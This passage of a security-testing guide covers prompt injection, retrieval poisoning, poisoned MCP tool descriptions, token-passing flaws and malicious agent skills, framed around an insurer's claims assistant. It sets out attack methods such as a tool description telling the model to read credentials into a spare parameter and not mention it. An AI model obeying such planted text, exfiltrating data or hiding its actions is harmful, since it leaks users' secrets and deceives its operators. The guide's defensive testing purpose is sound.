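Researchers had found a similar attack chain in the same product a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing e-mail that made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Willison (2025), in a note dated 11 June 2025, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The note used the phrase "lethal trifecta" five days before the post that made it well known.

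Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read everything Copilot sent out. Ravia proposes a rule that an e-mail from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model towards internal data. A tester can check this by planting a marker in an internal file, asking for it in an outside e-mail, and looking for the marker in every outgoing request, including requests for images.

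### A safe test with marked documents

The insurer's team works in the private copy of the assistant, with invented customers and a dummy outbox. The team writes perhaps twenty documents on different kinds of claim, because the result from a single document would depend too much on its wording. Each document contains a unique marker and an instruction to perform one harmless action, such as sending the marker to a test address.

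Each document needs a control copy in which a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the instruction. Without it, the team might attribute to the instruction an effect that any added sentence would have. Sung and colleagues used neutral text this way and found that it also changed the rankings in two of their three main retrievers. Running the same questions with neither version in the index provides a baseline for ordinary errors.

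Testers should e-mail the documents to the test mailbox, as an outsider would, so that the normal software collects and splits them. Pasting them straight into the database would skip two of the five steps. Someone who has not seen the documents should write the questions, using the phrasing of real customers. A tester who writes both will repeat words from one in the other without noticing, and in Sung's experiment two extra shared words more than doubled the retrieval rate. Testers should also ask questions on unrelated subjects to check whether the documents are retrieved when they shouldn't be.

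For every question, the team logs three events separately:

- **Retrieval:** the marked passage is in the text that the model received.
- **Compliance:** the model wrote a request for the planted action.
- **Action:** the software, with the live system's limits and approval rules, carried out the request.

If the database rarely retrieves the marked passages, the team can also put them directly into the prompt to measure compliance. That result belongs in a separate column, because the passages that the database selects may not be typical.

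### Multiplying the three rates

Suppose the team asks 1,000 relevant questions. The assistant retrieves a marked passage for 400 of them (40%), obeys it in 40 of those cases (10%), and the software permits the action in 20 of those (50%). The overall rate is

0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.02

or 20 actions per 1,000 relevant questions. If only a tenth of all incoming e-mails concern the subject of the planted documents, the rate over all e-mails would be about 2 in 1,000.

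| Change | Retrieved | Obeyed, if retrieved | Permitted, if obeyed | Actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| Halve retrieval | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Halve obedience | 40% | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Halve permission | 40% | 10% | 25% | 10 |
| Halve all three | 20% | 5% | 25% | 2.5 |

Halving any one rate prevents ten actions, so on these figures the insurer should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. The rates differ in how low they can go. A payment server that refuses every account except the claimant's own brings the permission rate for payments to strangers to zero, but nobody can promise an obedience rate of zero.

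The team has to measure the rates in sequence because each applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. The model obeyed in 40 of 1,000 questions, or 4%. A tester who used 4% as the obedience rate and multiplied it by the 40% retrieval rate would count retrieval twice and report 8 actions per 1,000 questions instead of 20.

A defence at one step can also change the rate at the next. If a filter removes half of the 400 retrieved passages, but only ones the model would have ignored, retrieval falls to 20%, obedience to the remaining passages rises to 20%, and the assistant still takes 20 wrong actions. The table's halved figures are therefore predictions, so the team has to run the whole sequence again after each change.

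The later rates are based on fewer cases. With these counts, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for retrieval and for obedience, but about 15 points for permission, which is based on only 40 requests. The team can narrow the permission margin by replaying more of the model's real requests against the payment limits. Asking the same question ten times improves only the estimate of obedience for that question, because the database will normally return the same passages each time.

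### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Published tests of filters that inspect retrieved passages have often been too easy. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning. At least eight used planted texts that, like PoisonedRAG's, contained the target question word for word, which a filter can learn to spot. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt one published filter, RAGuard, and removed the question from the planted texts. The database still retrieved 93% of them, while the share that the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

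Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the setting meant for use. This rate is the share of good documents that a filter wrongly removes. Kumar and Sahaym found that RAGuard removed about 10% of good documents, TrustRAG's first stage removed 24%, and a filter that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42%. If TrustRAG's rate held for the insurer, each question would lose an average of 1.2 of its five good passages. A filter that looks for unnatural text removed only 0.3%, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages in their test. They warn that an attacker who knows the defence can also get past their own filter.

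Sung and colleagues show the same trade-off with a simple rule that rejects documents sharing too many words with the question. On one collection, a strict setting cut the four-word attack's retrieval rate from 94% to 5.3%. Because good documents also share words with questions, this setting reduced the quality of ordinary search results from 0.465 to 0.082, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A looser setting kept the quality at 0.440 but let the attack through 78% of the time. Four published defences lowered the success rate of the attack that Nie and colleagues built for split and reranked documents from 89–96% to 65–86%, which is still far too high for an assistant that pays claims.

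**Marking untrusted text** aims instead to stop the model from obeying instructions in outside text. Microsoft's version, called Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes all of it, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out, and acknowledges that each method can affect how well the model does its task. Microsoft's account includes no success rates, but the insurer can measure its own by running the marked documents with and without Spotlighting, together with a few hundred honest questions.

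Allow-lists limit retrieval to approved sources. For web search, the insurer could accept only airlines, airports and weather services, but it would then lose answers about small hotels and local strikes. An approved site can still carry hostile text if outsiders can edit it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An allow-list wouldn't be useful for the mailbox, because the insurer wants to receive claims from people it has never heard from.

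Permission checks at query time are the most reliable way to prevent one customer from seeing another's documents. The database should apply them before it ranks passages, because discarding forbidden passages after ranking may leave the customer with one passage instead of five. With these checks in place, the assistant can no longer use other customers' similar past claims unless the insurer prepares anonymous summaries of them. The checks don't protect against false or hostile text in a document that the customer is allowed to read, including one that the customer wrote.

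For each defence, the team should report how many wrong actions it prevented and how many correct answers it spoiled on the same set of questions. Suppose a filter prevents ten wrong actions per 1,000 attacked questions but spoils 50 answers per 1,000 questions from honest customers. Nearly all of the insurer's customers are honest, so the insurer would probably do better to leave the filter off and have a clerk approve the payments.

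## Testing third-party tool servers

A hostile invoice can cost the travel insurer money only if the claims assistant acts on it, and the assistant acts through its tool servers for payments and e-mail. The model reads text from both servers, so an attack can also start at a tool server.

### From connection to result

The current version of MCP went live on 28 July 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced. In earlier versions, an application and a server opened a session with a handshake. The new version drops both the handshake and the session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and every request now carries its own version number and list of capabilities. An MCP "session" is therefore a series of separate requests. When the assistant writes to a customer, the series looks like this:

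| Step | What happens | What crosses the trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The agent framework contacts the e-mail server and presents a credential | The insurer's credential |
| Tool list | The server sends the name, description and parameters of each tool, and the framework puts them in the model's input | **The server's text reaches the model** |
| Choice | The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in its parameters | Nothing yet |
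| Call | The framework passes the request on, and the server sends the e-mail | **The model's words reach a real system** |
| Result | The server returns a reply or an error message, and the framework adds it to the model's input | **The server's text reaches the model again** |

The model receives the tool list before it chooses a tool, so a server can influence the assistant even if the assistant never uses that server's tools. Error messages can also influence it, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends showing them to the model so that it can correct its request. A server may also answer a call by asking for more information, such as a user name. The claims assistant runs without a user who could answer, so the team should check whether the framework would reply automatically and what it would send.

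The MCP specification says that servers "must" check all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. The matching duties for applications are mostly things they "should" do: ask a person before a sensitive operation, show values before sending them, check results before the model reads them, and keep a log. An agent framework that does none of this can still work with every MCP server. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification before July acknowledged that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent or tool safety. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), adds that ordinary controls such as authentication remain necessary but do not adequately cover the risks that agents bring.

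### Poisoned descriptions and interfering tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) demonstrates tool poisoning with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description instructs the model to first read a file of settings and credentials, put the contents into a spare parameter, and not mention doing so. The tool still returns the correct sum, so a user who looks only at the answer doesn't notice the attack.

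To test for this, the insurer's team replaces the e-mail server with a stand-in that offers the same tools. The team adds a harmless instruction, such as to put a marker in the subject line, to one tool's description. As with the planted documents, the control is a neutral sentence of equal length.

Unlike a planted document, a tool description normally reaches the model every time, so the 40% retrieval rate in the earlier worked example becomes 100%. With the same obedience and permission rates, a poisoned description would cause

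1.00 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

or 50 wrong actions per 1,000 claims instead of 20. If the marker never appears in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a common approximation to the 95% upper limit), provided that the runs are independent and resemble real claims.

One server's description can also change how the model uses another server's tools. For example, the e-mail server's description could include an instruction to send all refunds to a particular account. The payment server would then receive a well-formed request from its usual client, and its log would look normal. To detect this, the team processes fifty invented claims with only the payment server connected, then with both servers connected, and compares the payment requests. It should run each set-up twice before comparing them, because a model's requests vary a little even when nothing has changed.

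Different servers can also offer tools with the same name. The specification calls for unique names only within a single server, and recommends that applications connecting to several servers prefix each tool's name with an identifier. The server's own name is unsuitable as that identifier because two servers may share it. The team can give the stand-in server a tool with the same name as the payment tool and see which server receives the call.

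Servers can also label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these labels suggests that an application might approve a read-only tool automatically if it trusts the server, and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Applications must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a dishonest server can label any tool read-only. To test this, a red team can label the stand-in's sending tool read-only and check whether the framework skips an approval it would otherwise require.

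### Whether applications and models resist

In November 2025 Huang and colleagues tested seven client applications, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers. The seven included Claude Desktop, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Langflow. They connected each application to a malicious server in a closed environment and tried four attacks through poisoned descriptions: reading sensitive files, logging the user's tool calls, creating a phishing link and running code from elsewhere.

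Five of the seven applications (71%) did not check descriptions for suspicious content before giving them to the model. That figure is not an attack success rate, because the model may ignore the instruction or the user may refuse the call. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every value in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen text could be out of view. People who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to scroll. The insurer should check what its clerk's approval screen shows when a payment has an ordinary account number and a 2,000-character reference.

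Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The experiment can't really support this, since it varied the clients and mostly kept to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also didn't hold the model fully constant, because Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran an older Claude model, and Cursor used its default mix of models.

An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, varied the models instead. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, it used 45 live servers with 353 genuine tools to build 1,312 malicious test cases and ran them on 20 agents. The attack success rate reached 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini, and the highest refusal rate, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was under 3%. An attack can also fail without a refusal, because a model may overlook the malicious instruction or carry it out incorrectly.

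Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. Developers now train models against injection much more, so the 72.8% success rate is probably far too high for a leading model in late 2026, but neither experiment can show by how much. Most of the seven applications are desktop or coding assistants with a person at the keyboard, whereas the claims assistant mostly works alone. The insurer therefore needs to measure the success rate on its own model and agent framework.

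### Borrowed authority

A tool server usually needs permission to use another system. The e-mail server, for example, must log in to the insurer's mail provider. Many services grant permission with an access token, a string that identifies the caller and specifies what the caller may do. A server borrows authority when it acts with a credential it was not meant to use, which makes it a confused deputy.

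Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different service and forbids it from passing the token it receives on to the service behind it. An e-mail server that needs to reach the mail provider, for example, must obtain a separate token. Passing the original token on causes problems even without an attack. The mail provider's log may attribute the server's actions to somebody else, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains, and limits that depend on knowing the caller may stop working.

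The team can test the first rule by presenting each server with a valid token for the other. It should use test tokens that expire within minutes, because sending a working payment token to the e-mail developer's live server would leak it. For the second rule, the team runs its own copy of the e-mail server and points it at a dummy mail provider that records every credential it receives. If the dummy provider receives the agent framework's token unchanged, the server fails. The insurer can't run this test on the payment server, because the processor runs everything behind it, so the insurer has to ask the processor in writing whether the server passes tokens on unchanged.

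An attacker can also exploit consent that a user gave earlier. Suppose an employee once allowed the e-mail server to use the company mailbox, and the mail provider stored a cookie in her browser recording her consent. An attacker registers a new application with the e-mail server, gives his own return address, and sends her a link. When she opens it, the provider skips the consent page because of the cookie, and the attacker receives an authorisation code that he can exchange for access. The attack works only if the server uses one fixed identity at the provider for all its applications and does not show its own consent page. A tester can approve one application with a dummy account, start a request from a second application, and check that the server requests consent again.

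Since MCP no longer has sessions, a server that needs to keep track of something, such as a half-finished payment, gives the application a reference to send back with the next call. The server must not treat this reference as proof of identity. To test this, the team can start a payment from one test account at the processor and try to complete it from another with the same reference.

### Ordinary code flaws

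A tool server can have the same code flaws as other software in the chain, such as SQL injection and server-side request forgery. Testers should call the tools directly, without the model, and send values that the server should refuse, such as a payment of minus ten pounds, a file path outside the permitted folder, or a web address inside the company's network. This is quicker than getting a model to produce those values, and the outcome doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond. If the server accepts a value, the team then tests whether text in a customer's e-mail can make the model produce it.

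### A census of the public registry

It is harder to establish how common these weaknesses are. For *Same Name, Different Server* (September 2026), Kraishan copied the official public MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it with 31 text patterns covering eight kinds of weakness.

A pattern search raises many false alarms, so Kraishan labelled 414 rows by hand: 294 findings (42 from each of seven classes) and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Precision, the share of a class's findings that were real, ranged from 0.17 for command injection to 0.93 for unpinned dependencies (packages that a project installs without specifying an exact version).

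| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching unchecked web addresses | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Passing on the caller's token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | No findings to label | None |

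Unauthenticated exposure covers code that accepts connections from any network, switches off authentication or lets any website send requests. Of the 42 labelled findings, 30 were real, which gives a precision of 0.71. The correction is

9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

or roughly 980 of the 14,353 servers. Because 42 is a small sample, Kraishan gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction for command injection matters more, since it cuts the figure to about a sixth. A supplier who shows the insurer an uncorrected scan with six command-injection warnings may have only one real flaw, or none.

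The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the weaknesses that the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real weakness, and in both the server passed on the caller's token. Kraishan treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but it may not be small for a rare weakness. If the 120 files were typical of all 248,817 that the scanner read, even the lower end of the margin of error (0.5%) would mean more than a thousand missed files, compared with 98 servers flagged for this fault. Borrowed authority could therefore be several times as common as 0.54%, though two files are weak evidence.

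One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second labeller would have disagreed. Kraishan also used a static method, reading the code without running it or contacting any server. This method could miss a firewall protecting a server whose code accepts connections from everywhere, or dangerous settings on a server whose code looks harmless.

Popularity would give the insurer only limited help in choosing a safe e-mail server. High-severity findings were least common, at 7.5%, in the tenth of servers with the most GitHub stars and most common, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth, with no steady trend in between. An outdated connection method was a better warning sign. Among servers that still declared SSE, which MCP has deprecated, 44% had a high-severity finding.

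### Why approval at installation expires

Kraishan compared versions of the 8,900 servers in the registry that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% of these servers had changed their advertised description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, in that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Any rewritten description counts as silent, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake, so the share with a change that matters for security is surely lower.

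A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registered name but moved their network address to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine. But an application that already uses the server is not notified of the move, and neither it nor the registry can tell a routine change of host from a takeover.

These figures describe registry entries. The registry doesn't store the tool descriptions that the model reads, so the census can't show how often those descriptions changed. Among servers whose entries changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

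When an engineer at the insurer approves the e-mail server, she approves its current tool list, but the specification lets that list change. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when the list changes, but it isn't required to, and only applications that have subscribed would receive it. An application may keep a copy of the list for a period that the server sets, which is five minutes in the specification's example, so a new description could arrive many times a day. If the server runs on the developer's machines, the developer can also replace all its code without changing the list.

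The insurer can block or detect some of these changes by pinning the package of a server it runs itself, a saved copy of the tool list, and the host that the assistant connects to. Each pin covers different changes:

| Change | Pinned package | Pinned tool list | Pinned host |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code in a server that the insurer runs | Blocks it | Catches it only if the list changes too | No effect |
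| Rewritten description on a remote server | No effect | Catches it | No effect |
| Remote server moves to another host | No effect | Catches it only if the list changes too | Catches it |
| New code behind the same description and host | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hostile text in a tool's result | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only limits on what the assistant may do, such as a payment cap, help with the last two rows. Pinning also delays security fixes, as it does with the gateway.

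To test the pins, the team changes one word in the stand-in's description and checks that the assistant stops using the tool until a person has read the change. The team then moves the stand-in to another address and repeats the check.

The July version of MCP makes changes easier to spot, because a server may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next or in response to other requests. It may still vary the list by the caller's credential, because callers have different permissions, so a test account may receive a clean list while the insurer's real account receives a different one. The team should therefore save and compare the lists it fetches with the live credential, which it can do without calling any tools or moving any money.

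### A survey of live servers

Running servers can differ from their published code. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Four rounds of scanning confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with an automated tool, checked the strongest findings by hand, and reported 68 vulnerabilities. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were under embargo while the maintainers worked on fixes.

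When Padilla sent a piece of database code to one server's document-search tool, the reply grew much larger, which showed that the server had run the code as part of its query. Another server would fetch any web address. When Padilla gave it the address of an internal cloud service that hands out credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't prove, as Padilla claims, that the server could reach the service, because a blocked connection can also hang until it times out. The insurer's team can get firmer evidence in its private copy by running a small web server on the internal network and checking that web server's log for the request.

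In the survey, 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) had no OAuth, a standard way of issuing tokens that can expire and can limit what the caller may do. Many of these servers used other credentials, such as a fixed key, though Padilla sometimes describes the whole group as unauthenticated. Only one round counted the servers that offered tools without any credential, and there were 106 of them among 464 (23%). The sample leans towards open servers because Padilla excluded from the live tests any server that answered the first request with an authentication error.

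Some servers don't need OAuth. A server that publishes train times has nothing to protect, and one that the insurer runs on a closed network may need only a well-protected key. Servers that run as local programs rely on the operating system to control access, although the way MCP applications launch such programs is in dispute. For a payment server on the public internet, a fixed key is a weakness because anyone who copies it can use it until somebody notices. Some of the fixed tokens in Padilla's reports were empty or easy to guess. The tester should determine what a stolen credential would allow and for how long, then try an expired credential and one with fewer permissions.

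The survey and the census differ on how common tool poisoning is. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's tool flagged 47 of 414, about 11%. An earlier scan, cited by Huang and colleagues, found it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Padilla uses a broader definition, which includes tool lists that changed between two requests, and has not measured how many of the flags are false. Kraishan looked only for overt instructions in public code, and could not estimate how many poisoned descriptions the scanner's patterns miss because the hand-labelled sample contained none. On this evidence, overt poisoning seems rare in the official registry, but nobody has a reliable figure for disguised poisoning.

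Padilla's check for changing lists fetched the list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and fetched it again. This can expose a server that changes its list after its first use, but a server that waits several days would pass.

Static and live testing have different weaknesses. Reading the code can reveal that a server passes on the caller's token, while an outside tester sees only a normal reply. Live testing is better for exposure, because it shows directly whether a server answers a stranger, and for command injection, where five in six of Kraishan's static findings were wrong. However, it covers only the inputs the tester thinks of and the version running that day. Of 464 servers, 193 disappeared between two of Padilla's rounds, which were three days apart.

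If the developer publishes the e-mail server's code, the insurer can use both methods, first reading how the server handles tokens and builds its messages and then attacking a private copy. The insurer has no source code for the payment server, so its team can only use the processor's test account and written answers about the rest.

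## Testing plugin and skill marketplaces

The claims assistant's skill for foreign medical bills came from an online marketplace. The insurer can contact the developer of its e-mail server, but it knows the skill's publisher only by an account name. A marketplace lists tens of thousands of skills from strangers, lets almost anyone add another, and ranks them, which influences which one an engineer picks.

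The harmful part of a skill can be an ordinary sentence. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and several dozen other agent products have since adopted. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which has a name, a description and instructions in plain prose. Some skills also include scripts. When the agent starts, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt. The model reads the full instructions only if it judges from the description that the skill suits the task. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and the model sees the output but not the code.

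A hostile description reaches the model as soon as somebody installs the skill, even if the agent never uses it. A hostile script can copy passwords while correctly translating a hospital bill. A scanner that searches for dangerous code will miss a sentence instructing the agent to add each patient's passport number to a web request.

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) were more restricted than skills. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations on a formal list, and had to pass a review. Even so, an early evaluation by Iqbal and colleagues raised privacy and safety concerns. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) traces these concerns to third-party authors and reliance on natural-language descriptions. Skills share both features and run on the user's side.

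### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. At the time, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish there. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, which found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. According to The Hacker News (2026), these skills used fake prerequisites to get users to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. The attackers wanted passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

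Later totals are larger but not directly comparable. Koc and colleagues note that Koi raised its figure to 824 as the marketplace expanded. By 5 February the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which was responsible for 677. Koi had checked every skill listed at one time, while Antiy added up skills by publisher, so dividing Antiy's 1,184 by Koi's 2,857 to get 41% would not give a valid rate of malicious skills.

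Snyk, another security company, reported a much lower number. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, using data up to 3 February. They counted only skills a person had checked, and had no time to check everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy under a new name separately. Eight of the 76 were still available when the paper came out.

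The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Most skills have little honest feedback to counter this. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had no stars or comments. The median skill had 515 downloads, so a few hundred automated downloads could give a new skill more downloads than half the marketplace.

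### Malicious, vulnerable or merely powerful

Scanners can disagree about which skills are safe. Xiong and Zhang compared three that ClawHub uses: one based on a language model, one that searches for patterns in code and text, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products. The three disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

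Part of the reason is that they look for different things. The author of a *malicious* skill intends harm. A *vulnerable* skill could let an outsider misuse it even if its author is honest, for instance because it fetches web pages that may carry injected instructions. A *powerful* skill can do things like run commands and read passwords, which its task may require. The medical-bill skill could be all three, or just powerful.

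In June 2026 Koc and colleagues published data on 67,453 ClawHub skills, including the marketplace's own verdicts. For each verdict, this table gives the share of skills that a scanner flagged. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern search | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
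| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but hardly any of the malicious ones, because it mostly detects broad powers and poor disclosure. VirusTotal did the reverse because it recognises known malware in files. One skill with a clean verdict received SkillSpector's top score of 100. It copies meeting notes to the user's computer with the user's own login, and its description discloses this.

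These percentages don't measure accuracy, because a language model produced nearly all the verdicts and its inputs included the scanners' results. The team also works for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved human attention, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the pattern search. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

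*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) shows most clearly that a skill can be powerful without being malicious. The study covered 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp. Its scanner rated 5.4% of them malicious or suspicious, but about 70% could do at least one consequential thing, such as run commands or read files. Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious exposure, 1,306 were rated benign. A review that looks only for bad intent would approve all 1,306, and an outsider who later hijacked one would gain its powers. The company behind the study built the scanner, so the measurements aren't neutral, and repeat scans of 89 skills gave the same verdict only 84% of the time.

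### Reading the repository around a skill

A skill that scans a network for open ports looks like an attack tool on its own, but not inside a project for network administrators. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much this context changes whether a skill is judged suspicious. Using data from March 2026, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model check had flagged. They then had a model compare each skill with the documentation and code in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

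That large reduction doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. The model read only excerpts, and an attacker can write a plausible project to go with a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and found all of them benign, but a sample that small would contain no malicious repositories about 15% of the time even if one in ten were malicious. The comparison also left out ClawHub, which hosts skills itself, so there is no surrounding repository to read. The insurer should use the repository to explain an alarming feature, then decide whether the feature is acceptable in a system that pays claims.

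### What a flag is worth

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Take an invented marketplace with 60,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. Its scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

True flags: 60,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 540

False flags: 60,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 2,970

Share of flags that are right: 540 ÷ (540 + 2,970) ≈ 15%

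About five in six flags would fall on harmless skills. Detecting every malicious skill would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise the share to 65%. The share also depends on where and when the scan takes place. If 12% of skills were malicious, as Koi found in February, 71% of the original scanner's flags would be correct.

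A clean result is more informative in this example. The scanner misses 60 malicious skills among the 56,490 it doesn't flag, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. But this rate holds only if attackers don't prepare for the scanner. Snyk has published its scanner, so an attacker can run it on a draft skill and reword the instructions until they pass.

Small tests can make false alarms look rarer than they are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that none of 100 popular skills they took to be legitimate triggered their most serious warnings. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean nearly 1,800 false flags in the invented marketplace.

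### Vetting the medical-bill skill

The insurer has only one skill to vet, so it can examine that skill much more closely than a marketplace can. Its engineer starts with the publisher, checking whether a website or repository outside the marketplace links to the account and what else the account has published. Snyk found one party that had generated more than 40 malicious skills on a single pattern. A new account with one skill is harder to judge, since many honest publishers have accounts like that. A friendly reply is weak evidence of honesty, but the engineer should still ask the publisher who can release updates.

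Next, the engineer downloads the whole source folder, records its fingerprint and reads every file, including the description and any script not mentioned in the instructions. In Koc's data, the median SKILL.md with a clean verdict is under 4,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read. The engineer also looks up every package that the scripts install and every web address they use. An attacker may have registered a package with a name similar to the real one, so checking that a package exists isn't enough.

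Reading the skill won't show everything, so the team then runs it in the private copy of the assistant, whatever the scanners concluded. The team adds invented bills to the copy and puts dummy keys where a thief would look. It should record tool calls, network activity, file changes, commands and access to credentials, as Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) did in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*. It should also test the skill on bills in several languages and currencies, because a script may behave differently for each.

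Every bill also needs a control run without the skill. In the part of Pandey's study that included such controls, the agent ran commands and read its environment settings even when no skill was present.

Hossain and colleagues used both ordinary and hostile prompts. In one session, after a hostile prompt, a skill's agent scheduled ten background jobs in 29 seconds. The skill could be malicious, but it could equally be an honest one that an outsider can manipulate. The insurer should therefore keep results from ordinary and hostile prompts separate. Theft of a dummy key while the skill processes a normal bill is strong evidence of malice, but if the skill steals the key only after a bill containing hidden instructions, the team has found a vulnerability.

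An invented result for the medical-bill skill might look like this:

| Ability | Declared by the publisher | In the files | Seen in the run | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the attached bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Run a conversion script | No | Yes | Yes | Allow in a closed process |
| Fetch exchange rates | No | Yes | Yes | Allow one web address |
| Read the agent's stored keys | No | Yes | No | Remove the code |
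| Edit the agent's standing instructions | No | In an unused setup script | No | Delete the script and ask the publisher why it exists |

The "No" entries in the second column aren't unusual. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. A declaration also doesn't restrict anything. The standard format lists tools that the agent may use without asking, and has no field for access to passwords or keys.

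The last two rows show why the team can't rely on the run alone. About half the skills in Pandey's study had files that could run commands, but only about one in twelve did so in its single test session. The study also found setup scripts that would change an agent's configuration, although nothing in the skill referred to them.

The insurer's own system therefore has to set the permissions. The skill should run in a process that can read the current bill and write a result, without the payment key or the mailbox password. If it needs exchange rates, a proxy can allow it to reach only the address that supplies them. Even with these limits, a malicious script could still misstate the amount on a bill, so a clerk should compare the converted sum with the original before paying.

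Li and colleagues note that a user's approval applies to a skill's name and not to a particular version of its files. The insurer should therefore keep its vetted copy, turn off automatic updates and repeat the review whenever the fingerprint changes. Pinning the folder is not enough if the skill downloads packages or instructions when it runs. In Pandey's study, 99% of the skills that relied on outside packages or similar components left at least one unpinned.

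In June 2026, Air Security tested an attack that kept its instructions outside the skill. According to Li and colleagues, Air Security's researchers published a skill with harmless files that sent agents to a web page for documentation. After the skill passed review, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner had passed the skill, and changing the page would not have changed the skill's fingerprint. The insurer should copy any such page into the reviewed folder or reject the skill.

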